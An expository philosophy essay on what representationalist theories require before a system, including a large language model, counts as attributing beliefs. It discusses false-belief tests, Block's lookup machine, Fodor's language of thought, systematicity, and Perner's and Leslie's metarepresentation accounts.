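# What representationalist theories require before a system counts as attributing beliefs

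## The question and the terms it needs

Belief attribution is the act of representing another agent as believing something, whether or not the belief is true. It is part of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to reason about the mental states of others. Representationalism is the view that having a belief consists in having an internal state that has the belief's content and plays the right causal role. A representationalist therefore asks whether a child, an animal or a computer program gives the right answers about what a person believes, and also whether it has an internal state that represents that belief and helps produce the answers. Philosophers have debated versions of this question for decades, and it now matters in practice because large language models, the programs behind chatbots, pass tests that psychologists wrote for children.

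The best known of these tests is a short play with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used the play to test their prediction that autistic children cannot attribute beliefs to others, with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome as controls. They took the method from the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner.

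The test works because Sally's belief is false. Had she watched Anne move the marble, a child could answer correctly just by saying where the marble is, without thinking about Sally. In the actual story, that shortcut gives the wrong answer, the box. But a child could still pass by always naming the place where the object started. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe another shortcut in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a language model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually there. A correct answer is therefore some evidence of belief attribution, and how much depends on which shortcuts the experimenter has ruled out.

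### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Because English has finitely many words and people type at a limited speed, the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. In his thought experiment, a team of programmers writes down every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding at each point what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A very simple machine then uses this list to converse with a judge. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It would reply sensibly to anything, but in Block's judgement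 it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and all the intelligence it shows is that of the programmers.

Block was arguing against a theory of intelligence. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. The same machine raises a problem for belief attribution. Its list includes conversations in which the judge tells the Sally–Anne story, and the stored reply in each is "the basket". Nothing in the machine stands for Sally or for what she saw; a programmer worked out her belief in advance.

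One objection to Block is that he merely gives the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He answered with a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Nobody who learns the method still credits the player with the brilliant play, so the ordinary concept already takes account of how a performance is produced. He noted that the example rules out one kind of inner process but leaves many others open, so Martians whose minds worked quite differently from human ones could still be intelligent. He also admitted that he could not say exactly what his machine lacked, beyond a certain "richness" of information processing. Representationalists have a more definite answer, at least for belief, which is that the machine lacks internal states with the right contents and causal roles.

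### Views that need no inner state of this kind

Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of the representationalist picture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). In its example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for days, and then mentions it to a daughter when a video about molluscs comes on. The natural explanation is that Kai stored a representation of the fact, the video called it up, and it helped cause the remark.

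Daniel Dennett, the best-known opponent of this picture, argued in *True Believers* (1981) that belief is a matter of successful prediction. To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On this view, any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer, and there is nothing more to being one. Dennett did think that only a system with a rich internal organisation could meet this standard, but he held that the organisation only makes the predictable pattern of behaviour possible, and that the pattern is what makes the system a believer.

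According to Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism, first set out in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and reason in certain ways. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he imagines an alien whose inner architecture is entirely unlike ours. It recoils from plaid dungarees, refuses to buy them and thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most people would say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He argues that people care about each other's beliefs because they care what others will do, feel and infer. Since he counts conscious experience among the relevant dispositions, he proposes a separate term, belief*, for robots and language models that may have only the behavioural part.

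On both views, a system given the Sally–Anne story attributes the false belief to Sally if it answers, predicts and (for Schwitzgebel) feels as an attributor of that belief would, over a wide enough range of cases. The representationalist can grant that this pattern is good evidence, but takes it as evidence of an inner state and identifies the belief with that state in its causal role. For the dispositionalist, such a state is one possible means of producing the pattern.

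### Vehicle, content and attitude

A representation's vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, and its content is what it represents. In a printed sentence the vehicle is the ink. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different vehicles with the same content. In a brain the vehicle might be a pattern of firing, and in an artificial neural network a pattern of numbers. The distinction is easy to lose. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that machine-learning researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for the vehicle and sometimes for the content.

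A propositional attitude is a relation, such as believing or wanting, between an agent and a content. Sally can believe, hope or doubt that the marble is in the basket, and these are three different attitudes to the same content.

Someone who watches the play and understands it believes that the marble is in the box. They also represent Sally as believing that it is in the basket. This attribution is itself a belief about Sally, and it is true even though Sally's belief is false. So a state with the content "the marble is in the basket" could be the onlooker's own mistaken belief, a memory of where the marble used to be, or part of an attribution to Sally. Finding such a state inside a system does not by itself show which of these it is.

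Standards for a system's own beliefs do not carry over to the beliefs it attributes to others either. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal that an internal state counts as belief-like only if, among other things, it tracks the truth. A state that represents Sally's belief should track what Sally takes to be true, and in this story she is wrong about where the marble is.

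### When a state counts as representing

According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have largely converged on an information condition and a use condition, and any adequate theory must also explain how a representation can be mistaken.

The information condition is that the state must reliably vary with what it represents. Yetman states it with mutual information, a measure of how much the value of one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

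I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z)

Here H(R) is the entropy of the internal state R, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(R | z) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows the feature z. Suppose that in half of a set of stories Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, and in the other half she thinks it is in the box. A two-valued state that always follows her belief carries one bit of information about it, and a state that takes its values at random carries none. The condition is easy to meet, since a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it as well as about the city's streets.

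The use condition requires later processing to rely on the state in a way that fits its content. Someone who uses the map only to soak up spilt milk is using it, but not as a map. If a system represents Sally's belief, changing the state from "basket" to "box" should change its prediction of where she will look, but not its answer about where the marble really is. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's warning that without such a restriction, every causal step between a network's input and its output counts as a "representation", and the word no longer explains anything.

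A representation, unlike a mere effect, can be wrong. Suppose a neural state in a frog responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If its content were whatever causes it, the content would be "fly or bee" and the frog could never be mistaken. Theorists usually avoid this problem by asking what the state is supposed to respond to, given its history of selection or learning, though some give a larger role to structure shared between a representation and what it represents. Sally can be wrong about where the marble is, and an onlooker can be wrong about what she believes. An onlooker who thinks Sally will look in the box has misrepresented her belief, even though the marble is there.

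### What happens inside a language model

Most experiments relevant to these conditions use large language models, nearly all of which have a design called the transformer. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. To write a reply, it selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation.

The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that accumulates information from layer to layer. Attention moves information between tokens by giving each token a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it, with more weight on the relevant ones. In "The student chose the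 class because it was easy", attention can add information about the class to the vector at "it". In a false-belief story, it could give the vector at the final question the information, from several sentences earlier, that Sally had left the room.

Activations are the temporary numbers the network computes for one input, including the running vectors. Weights are the numbers it learned in training, which stay the same for every input. What Sally believes in a newly invented story can therefore be present only in the activations. Any general ability the network has to handle people who miss things must be in the weights.

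Training has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text, often trillions of words. In post-training, its developers train it to follow instructions, using example conversations and replies that people have ranked. The developers also teach the most advanced models to write out their reasoning before they answer. To study the trained network, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a feature from the network's activations. In activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, they replace activations in one run with those from another to see how the output changes.

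A language model differs from Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Yetman goes further and argues that representations drive the models' behaviour in at least some cases, while staying neutral on whether any of those representations amount to beliefs. A model that neither looks up its replies nor represents Sally's mind could still give the right answer to most stories by using shallow regularities, such as the association between forks and kitchens.

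### Human answers or human computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman think that much of the dispute over theory of mind in language models comes from disagreement about what to measure. When a person observes an action A and infers a mental state M from it, f is the computation that takes the person from A to M. An evaluator may ask whether a language model arrives at the same M, or whether it uses the same f. They add a stricter claim, that f is theory-like, meaning that it is a model of how beliefs and desires lead to action, which the observer runs backwards from the action to its causes. Each stricter claim includes the weaker ones.

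They compare the case to multiplication, where a table of products matches human answers without containing any method of multiplying. They also imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a mark on its own forehead. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in view. The robot passes, but we need not conclude that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for animals.

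This distinction sorts the earlier evidence fairly well. The favourable results mostly compare answers, while the unfavourable ones come from tests meant to expose a difference in the computation. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4, a 2023 model, solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about the level of six-year-olds. Other researchers then changed details of such tasks. In one, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When the bag was made transparent, models that had handled the original still expected the character to believe the label. People also do worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models did, so these results are not clean evidence either.

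Hu and colleagues hold that theory of mind should be judged by a system's computations rather than its behaviour. They argue that nobody can list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible, and that developers can train a model on the items it failed. They compare such training to adding an entry to a multiplication table after each mistake, which increases the number of correct answers without producing the ability to multiply. If they are right, a newer model's success on the altered stories does not show how it succeeded.

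Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, adopt the strict reading. They define theory of mind as a causal model of mental states and behaviour, argue that existing benchmarks do not test for such a causal model, and conclude that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, does not meet the definition. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025) instead distinguishes predicting what a partner will do from adapting one's own behaviour to it. Many open-source models predicted well but struggled to adapt, even to partners who followed very simple rules.

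The representationalist's question is close to the one about computations but not the same. A system could represent Sally's belief and use it by a method that no human uses, as Block's Martians might. People, for their part, sometimes answer by shortcut, so copying the human computation would not always amount to attributing a belief. What the representationalist wants is an internal state with the right content and the right role, whoever's method it resembles. Representationalists broadly agree on those two requirements, and they part company over the four that follow them here:

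- Content: the system has an internal state that carries what Sally believes, that the marble is in the basket.
- Causal role: that state helps produce the system's answers about her, in a way that fits its content.
- Explicitness: the content has a distinct state of its own that other processes can use directly, and does not merely shape processing through the way the system is organised.
- Recombination: a system that can attribute this belief to Sally can also attribute it to Anne, and can attribute to Sally the belief that the marble is in the box.
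- Representing belief as belief: the system represents the content as something that Sally takes to be true and that may be false.
- Meaning of its own: the state has its content by itself, and does not borrow it from the people who wrote the training text or who read the answers.

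## The view that beliefs must be sentence-like symbols

Jerry Fodor required more explicitness and recombination than most other representationalists. On his view, to believe that the marble is in the basket is to stand in a computational relation to an inner symbol that means that the marble is in the basket. The symbol belongs to a language of thought, which has a vocabulary and a grammar. Crane explains in *The Language of Thought* that holders of this view mean it literally and think that a person who believes something has a sentence with that content "written" in their head. The sentence would be encoded in a state of the brain and need not resemble English.

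The computational relation is the way the system stores and uses the symbol. Philosophers often picture each such relation as a box. A sentence in the "belief box" guides action and inference as if it were true, while the same sentence in the "desire box" is one the person tries to make true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, each kind of attitude corresponds to exactly one such relation.

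In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor set three conditions that a scientific psychology must meet to vindicate the everyday idea of belief. It must posit states that can be true or false or, for desires, fulfilled or frustrated. These states must have causal powers. And the generalisations people rely on in daily life, such as that people look for a thing where they think it is, must be largely true of these states. So Sally's state must cause her to walk to the basket, and this action must fit the state's content.

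It isn't obvious how a physical state could have effects that fit its meaning, since neurons and transistors don't respond to meanings. Fodor's answer uses an idea from logic: a machine can follow a rule to write P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears. The rule mentions only the expression's shape, yet it never leads from a truth to a falsehood. If thinking consists of operations like this, symbols have their effects because of their shapes, and the rules ensure that those effects fit the symbols' meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor's original case for the view, in 1975, was that the best psychological theories already assumed a language of thought.

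### What the view asks of an attributer

Someone who has watched the play with Sally and Anne would have at least these two sentences in their belief box:

- IN(marble, box)
- BELIEVES(Sally, IN(marble, basket))

The sentence about Sally contains IN(marble, basket), but the onlooker does not have IN(marble, basket) in the belief box by itself, so the two sentences don't conflict. If the onlooker also has WANTS(Sally, marble) and a rule for inferring LOOKS-IN(x, z) from BELIEVES(x, IN(y, z)) and WANTS(x, y), the onlooker can derive LOOKS-IN(Sally, basket). Because x, y and z are variables, the same rule covers other people, objects and places. The rule does not use the marble's actual location. The psychologist Alan Leslie also gave belief reports an inner structure, though his main concern was how the mind keeps the reported content apart from fact.

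Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), spelled out what it takes to have symbols of this kind. They compared "Classical" models, which work on structured symbols, with connectionist models, which are networks of simple units that excite and inhibit each other. They define Classical models by two claims. The first is that complex representations have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. The second is that mental processes respond to that structure, so a rule that applies to P&Q also applies to (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F). Both claims are about the physical system, so the parts must correspond to real features of the brain state or machine state and must help cause what the system does.

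Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that both infer A from A&B. One writes expressions on a tape, and its "A&B" contains an "A". The other is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The node has no parts corresponding to those of its label, and the network would run identically if someone swapped the labels. The same problem arises when researchers probe a network's activations. A researcher who finds a pattern and calls it "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" has given a structured name to something that may have no structure.

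Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a Classical machine needs explicit data, meaning the expressions it works on, but that engineers can wire in its program. On their account, then, an attributer needs a symbol for Sally's belief but not for the rule that people act on their beliefs. Dennett's chess program is a harder case for Fodor, because it seems to want its queen out early although it contains no symbol with that content.

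### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument that thoughts need this much structure begins with language. Someone who learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. But any real speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John".

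1. The ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand others that have the same parts. This is what they mean by calling it systematic.
2. The best explanation is that sentences have parts. A speaker who knows the words, and knows the pattern "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase", has both sentences at once.
3. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so thought is systematic too.
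4. For a representationalist, having a thought means being in a representational state. The states for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" must therefore consist of the same parts.
5. Mental representations therefore have inner structure, and there is a language of thought.
6. Connectionist networks, as such, don't have representations with that structure. At the level of thought, then, the mind is not a connectionist network.

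An older argument had appealed to productivity, the ability in principle to understand infinitely many sentences, but connectionists could deny that people have it. The argument from systematicity needs only the observation that nobody's mind is "punctate", consisting of, say, seventy-four unrelated thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animal minds were not punctate either. It would be strange if an animal could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square. They admitted that this was an empirical question and that they were betting on the answer.

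Inference shows the same pattern. Anyone who infers that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a version naming four people, also infers it from a version naming three. A designer could build a network that draws the inference from two or four names but not three, or only from premises it acquired on a particular day.

The argument applies well to belief attribution, because a person can both have beliefs and be what a belief is about. Take "Sally thinks Anne is outside" and "Anne thinks Sally is outside". A network might represent the first with the features "Sally-as-thinker" and "Anne-as-thought-about", and the second with "Anne-as-thinker" and "Sally-as-thought-about". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to a proposal of this kind by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. If "Sally-as-thinker" and "Sally-as-thought-about" are separate basic features, they are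 no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle". That leaves unexplained why everyone who can represent one of the two thoughts can represent the other.

The parts must also keep their meaning from one thought to the next. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Likewise, to predict that Sally will walk to the basket over there, an onlooker needs "basket" to refer to the same object inside the report of her belief as outside it.

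*Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If networks cannot explain systematicity, connectionism is not an adequate theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, connectionism is not an alternative to Fodor's theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn were happy to treat networks as a theory of how brains implement symbols. A VAX, a common computer of the time, is physically a network of elements that switch when their input passes a threshold, yet it processes symbols in the ordinary way. So being a neural network does not disqualify a language model. If researchers found structured symbols for Sally's belief inside one, Fodor's side could count that as a success for their theory.

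### A language with four sentences

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) restate the argument with a much smaller case in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. Imagine a population of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. One could describe each mind with a lookup table that lists the four sentences, or with a grammar in which a and b are terms and a sentence is any term, then R, then any term. The table and the grammar allow the same sentences, so nothing these minds say could distinguish the two descriptions.

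The grammar explains why every mind in the population has all four sentences, whereas the table theory leaves this as a coincidence. A table can hold any of the fifteen possible selections of one or more sentences from the four, so one mind might have had aRb without bRa, and another only bRa and bRb. Under the grammar, a mind that has both terms and R automatically has all four. If the minds then learn a third term, c, the grammar gives them nine sentences, while a mind with a table still has four until someone adds the other five.

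The case looks familiar when belief reports replace the sentences. Sally may believe that the marble is in the basket or that it is in the box, and so may Anne, which gives four possible attributions. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up stored replies, could have all four and still lack a fifth about a new character.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that a specially trained transformer had met the systematicity challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the challenge is to explain why punctate minds don't exist, not to show that a network can behave systematically, and that the explanation requires a level of description at which sentences have parts. They say a brain might even use a list to store a language as small as the one the network learned, since that is probably the most efficient way to do it. They add that the network's behaviour also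 fell short, because of 100 new strings of familiar words, it got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours and 25 under none. This result concerns a small network with a single task, so it is weak evidence about large language models.

The restatement is clearer than the original, but it also shows why the argument is hard to apply to a single system. "Why do all minds of this kind have all four?" is a question about a population. To determine whether one particular language model represents Sally's belief, researchers have to find out whether its successes come from something like a lookup table or something like a grammar. They could test the model with new characters and places, or examine its internal workings.

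### Structure made of vectors

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted that thought is systematic and that symbols explain this easily, but he argued that neural networks can also have the required structure. In his scheme, each role, such as "thinker" or "thought-about", has its own vector, and so does each filler, such as Sally or Anne. The network binds a filler to a role by taking their tensor product, a grid made by multiplying each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. It then adds together the grids for all the filler-role pairs.

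Suppose Sally is (1, 0) and Anne is (0, 1), and suppose "thinker" is also (1, 0) and "thought-about" is (0, 1). With fillers down the rows and roles across the columns:

- Sally thinks about Anne: Sally⊗thinker + Anne⊗thought-about = [1 0; 0 1]
- Anne thinks about Sally: Anne⊗thinker + Sally⊗thought-about = [0 1; 1 0]

Multiplying either grid by the "thinker" vector gives the vector for whoever is doing the thinking. The two thoughts combine the same four vectors in different ways, as the systematicity argument requires, and "Sally-as-thinker" is no longer a basic feature.

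A symbolist can reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn required parts that are physically present and do the causing. In this example, each entry belongs to one filler in one role. But with ordinary vectors, where most numbers are not zero, each entry of the sum mixes contributions from all the bindings. The parts can be computed from the sum, but the sum doesn't contain them the way "A&B" on a tape contains "A". A defender of networks can answer that if later processing extracts the thinker and uses it, the thinker's identity makes a causal difference even if no separate entries encode it. This answer has the advantage of being testable in belief attribution, because experimenters can change the encoded thinker and see how the prediction changes.

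Another early reply, Chater and Oaksford's *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), pointed to the many attempts to build structured representations in networks and concluded that structure could not be the main point of disagreement. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists models by five sets of designers that people had proposed as meeting the challenge, but adds that it was generally unclear whether the models did.

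### Symbols without systematicity

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that a symbol system doesn't guarantee systematicity either. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, describe his example of a machine with symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loving, hating and fearing. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the reverse of any of them. The meanings of its sentences depend on their parts in the normal way, yet it can represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John.

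A recursive grammar, whose rules can apply to their own output, closes only part of the gap. It guarantees that a machine that can represent a sentence can also represent its negation, and the negation of that. But it doesn't guarantee that a machine that can represent one of the sentences about John and Mary can represent the other. Aizawa showed that for any finite set of sentences, one can write a recursive grammar that produces some of them and leaves out the rest.

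Aizawa compared the problem to one in astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could explain this only by adding a special assumption that tied the two planets' circles to the Sun. In Copernicus's system it follows from the arrangement of the orbits. Connectionists who add an assumption to make their networks systematic are in Ptolemy's position, and Aizawa thinks believers in a language of thought are too.

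Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can build a symbol system that can't form some combinations of its terms, but reply that this takes deliberate effort. Under the plain rule, any term can fill any slot. To block some combinations, the designer has to split the terms into groups and write a rule that treats the groups differently, which makes the grammar strictly more complicated. Symbol systems, unlike networks, are therefore systematic by default.

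This reply defends a weaker argument than Fodor and Pylyshyn's, which held that any Classical mind must be systematic. On the "by default" version, symbols are only the simplest explanation of systematicity, and what counts as simplest depends on the components the system is built from. A defender of networks could say that a network with limited room for memorising, which has to handle stories about countless characters, would also need fewer resources for one general procedure than for a separate entry for each character. Whether training produces such a procedure is an empirical question.

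### Theories of mind as specialised languages

Most of this debate concerned thought in general, but Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, apply Fodor's idea to belief attribution. They propose that a person's theory of mind is a small programming language specialised for describing agents, and that thinking about a social situation is like writing a program in it. Fodor's idea is usually taken to involve one general-purpose language, but they propose several, each for its own subject.

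Their model is memo, a programming language that cognitive scientists use, whose basic words include "knows", "thinks", "wants" and "chooses". Suppose Ali picks a bar b after work with probability proportional to exp(quality(b) − distance(b)). Zoe hopes to run into him but doesn't know where he is. To model her, the programmer writes that Zoe thinks Ali chooses a bar in that way, and then that she chooses the bar with the highest expected score, where meeting him earns 10 points and missing him earns none. The "thinks" statement contains a whole model of Ali, and further statements can nest inside that, so the language can also express what Zoe thinks Ali thinks Zoe will do. A fixed causal diagram, the more common way to model such reasoning, has a set number of parts, so it can't add further levels of nesting.

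The rules of memo also exclude some thoughts. If the programmer forgets that Zoe is uncertain and has her choose the bar where Ali is, memo rejects the program. A general-purpose probabilistic language accepts a similar mistake and calculates that the two will almost certainly meet, as if Zoe knew where Ali was. The theory of mind therefore lies in memo's grammar, including what it forbids. This gives Fodor's view a definite proposal about what the symbol BELIEVES does, which it had lacked.

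Fodor himself doubted that a specialised system could attribute beliefs, since almost any fact might bear on what someone believes. Chandra and colleagues answer by comparing memo to SQL, the standard language for searching databases. SQL contains no information about apartments, but people can use it to search for them by supplying the facts. Likewise, memo has no built-in knowledge about bars and distances, so that knowledge must come from outside.

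To model a three-year-old, they remove "thinks" and "observes" and keep the rest. They test the result on a task in which a child sees that a candy box contains a pencil, and must say what a friend outside will expect to find. In full memo, the friend thinks that the contents match the label, and guesses candy. In the cut-down version the closest available statement is that the friend knows what is in the box, so the friend guesses pencil, which is the mistake three-year-olds make. The proposal has other consequences:

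- Children should understand desires before false beliefs, because "wants" looks ahead to what might happen next and needs no nested model of the world. The cut-down language does handle a task in which toddlers give an adult the broccoli she likes instead of the crackers they prefer themselves.
- They should attribute knowledge before belief. "Knows" just points to a fact the onlooker already has.
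- Everything the younger child can express should remain expressible for the older one, since every program in the smaller language also runs in the larger.
- A child in transition may use both languages side by side, as programmers used two incompatible versions of Python for years, and so give inconsistent answers on the same day.

Most of this fits findings that psychologists already had, so it is more a good fit than a successful prediction. Chandra and colleagues also stipulate that three-year-olds fail because they cannot represent false beliefs, which other researchers dispute. They don't claim that memo is the best possible model of the adult mind. Their smaller language combines structured symbols freely but still can't represent a friend who is wrong. Symbolic structure alone is therefore not enough to attribute beliefs, even if Fodor is right that it is necessary.

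Some AI systems now store beliefs as literal sentences. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe language agents, programs that wrap a language model in a larger system with text files for observations, plans and goals. In one simulated town, each character records what it sees as English sentences, and the program feeds the relevant ones back to the model when the character decides what to do. They argue that the best candidate for such an agent believing something is its having a sentence with that content in its file. If the file contained "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket", the agent would have an explicit, structured symbol for Sally's belief, made of words that would recur in other entries.

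Fodor's view also requires that processing respond to the symbol's structure, and the two kinds of system differ on this. Chandra and colleagues connected a language model to memo and gave it a story in which Travis, who lives in San Diego, buys a plane ticket to visit Rachel at her University of California campus. They asked whether Travis thinks she studies at Irvine. The model listed the campuses and the cost of reaching each, then wrote a memo program. Running the program gave the answer that he probably doesn't. The program inferred Travis's belief from his ticket using explicit rules that people can read. In a language agent, the sentence goes back into the neural network, and whether the network handles "Sally", "thinks" and "basket" as parts with their own roles depends on its activations.

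## The view that a belief must be represented as a belief

A system could store the sentence "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" without having a concept of thinking. The psychologists Josef Perner and Alan Leslie both argued that attributing a belief takes metarepresentation, which means representing a representation as a representation. A baby who chews a photograph of the family dog represents the photograph, but only as something to chew. An older child who says that it shows the dog represents it as a picture. On both accounts, attributing a belief likewise requires representing a state of mind as a representation. Perner and Leslie disagree about what this involves, and about whether children can do it at two or only at four.

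### Perner: a belief can be wrong

In *Understanding the Representational Mind* (1991), Perner argues that to attribute a belief, a child must grasp that the belief is about the world and can be wrong. Suppose a three-year-old knows that the marble is in the box but can imagine it in the basket, and connects Sally with the imagined situation. This is not yet attributing a belief, because the child may not see that Sally takes the marble to be in the basket here and now. Perner, Leekam and colleagues (1998) write in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion* that a belief has to make a claim about the real situation, or it would be "just a thought" in the head. A system that stored only where each person last saw each object would answer "basket" when asked where Sally will look, but Perner would not count that as attributing a belief.

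Much of the evidence that children gain this understanding at about four comes from the experiment on which the Sally–Anne play is based. Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, showed two sketches with the same plot to children aged three to nine, who had to point to where the character would look for the object. None of the three-year-olds pointed to the object's original place in both sketches, but 57% of children aged four to six did, as did 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains few of the errors, since the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly usually remembered where the object started.

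In the next part of the sketches, the character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. Since the character believes the object is still in its original place, they would name that place to the friend and the other place, where the object really is, to the rival. Children who had answered the first question correctly got this right 85% of the time, whatever their age. That result matters more than the pass rates because a child could answer the first question just by naming the starting place, but that shortcut would not help with a lie that is accidentally true.

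### Leslie: contents in quotation marks

Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, begins by asking why pretending doesn't damage a toddler's knowledge of the world. Children between 18 and 24 months are still learning what telephones are. If a mother holds a banana to her ear and talks into it, and her child simply records that this banana is a telephone, the child's concept of a telephone will soon include bananas. The more children pretended, the more confused their concepts would become. In fact, children who pretend know that the banana is a banana.

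Leslie's solution was a mechanism that he called the decoupler. In the banana case it works as follows:

1. The child sees the object and forms an ordinary representation, *this is a banana*. This one keeps working normally, so the child could still peel the banana and eat it.
2. The decoupler copies the representation and puts the copy in quotation marks.
3. It changes the copy by drawing on what the child knows about telephones, which gives "this banana is a telephone". Outside quotation marks this would be nonsense.
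4. It attaches the quoted content to an agent and an attitude: Mother PRETENDS "this banana is a telephone".
5. It ties the words "this banana" to the actual banana in the mother's hand. Leslie calls this anchoring.

Leslie (1994) later wrote the result as: mother PRETENDS (of) the banana (that) "it is a telephone". The format has places for an agent, an attitude, an object and a quoted content. The quotation marks cut the content's usual links to fact and action, and the attitude, here PRETENDS, specifies how the agent relates to that content.

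Leslie supported the idea by comparing pretence with sentences about mental states. Sarah-Jane may believe that the prime minister lives at 10 Downing Street without believing that Mrs Thatcher does, even though Mrs Thatcher was prime minister when he wrote. "John believes the cat is white" can be true whatever colour the cat is. And someone can believe that the king of France is bald although France has no king. These cases match three kinds of pretending, in which children treat one object as another, pretend that a clean doll has a dirty face, and imagine spoons that aren't there. Leslie thought they matched because talk about beliefs and pretend play share one underlying form of representation.

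The quotation marks also restrict what the child may infer. A toddler who pretends that an empty cup contains tea can turn it over and pretend that the table is wet. The child uses the ordinary rule that liquids spill from upturned cups, and needs no special rules for pretending. But because the rule's input was in quotation marks, its output must be too, so the child does not conclude that the real table needs wiping.

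Sally's belief fits the same format. The onlooker's own representation is *the marble is in the box*, and it keeps working. The onlooker also remembers that Sally saw the marble go into the basket and did not see Anne move it. The decoupler takes the content *the marble is in the basket* from memory, puts it in quotation marks and adds the agent and the attitude:

Sally BELIEVES (of) the marble (that) "it is in the basket"

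The object in this formula is the real marble, now in the box, so the attribution and the onlooker's own belief are about the same marble. The onlooker then infers where Sally will look. This prediction is not in quotation marks, since it is an ordinary representation that the onlooker can act on. Fodor's symbol BELIEVES already had an agent and a content. Leslie's proposal adds an account of how a mind can work with the content without coming to believe it.

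### Do two-year-olds have the ability?

According to Friedman and Leslie (2007), children's ability to pretend and their ability to recognise pretence in others depend on the same innate concept, PRETEND. Leslie believed the concept must be innate because children could not learn it by observation. Nobody can see or hear a mental state, and a child who lacked the concept would not know what the word "pretend" refers to.

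One objection is that if two-year-olds had metarepresentation, they should not need two more years to understand Sally's false belief. Leslie replied that children have to work out much more in Sally's case. A mother who pretends makes her pretence obvious, with exaggerated gestures and perhaps the words "This is a telephone!" A false belief comes with no such signals, so the child has to reason from the events to what Sally could see, then to what she believes, and then to what she will do. Leslie added that three-year-olds may understand thoughts as immaterial things and therefore find it hard to see how thoughts can have causes and effects in the world.

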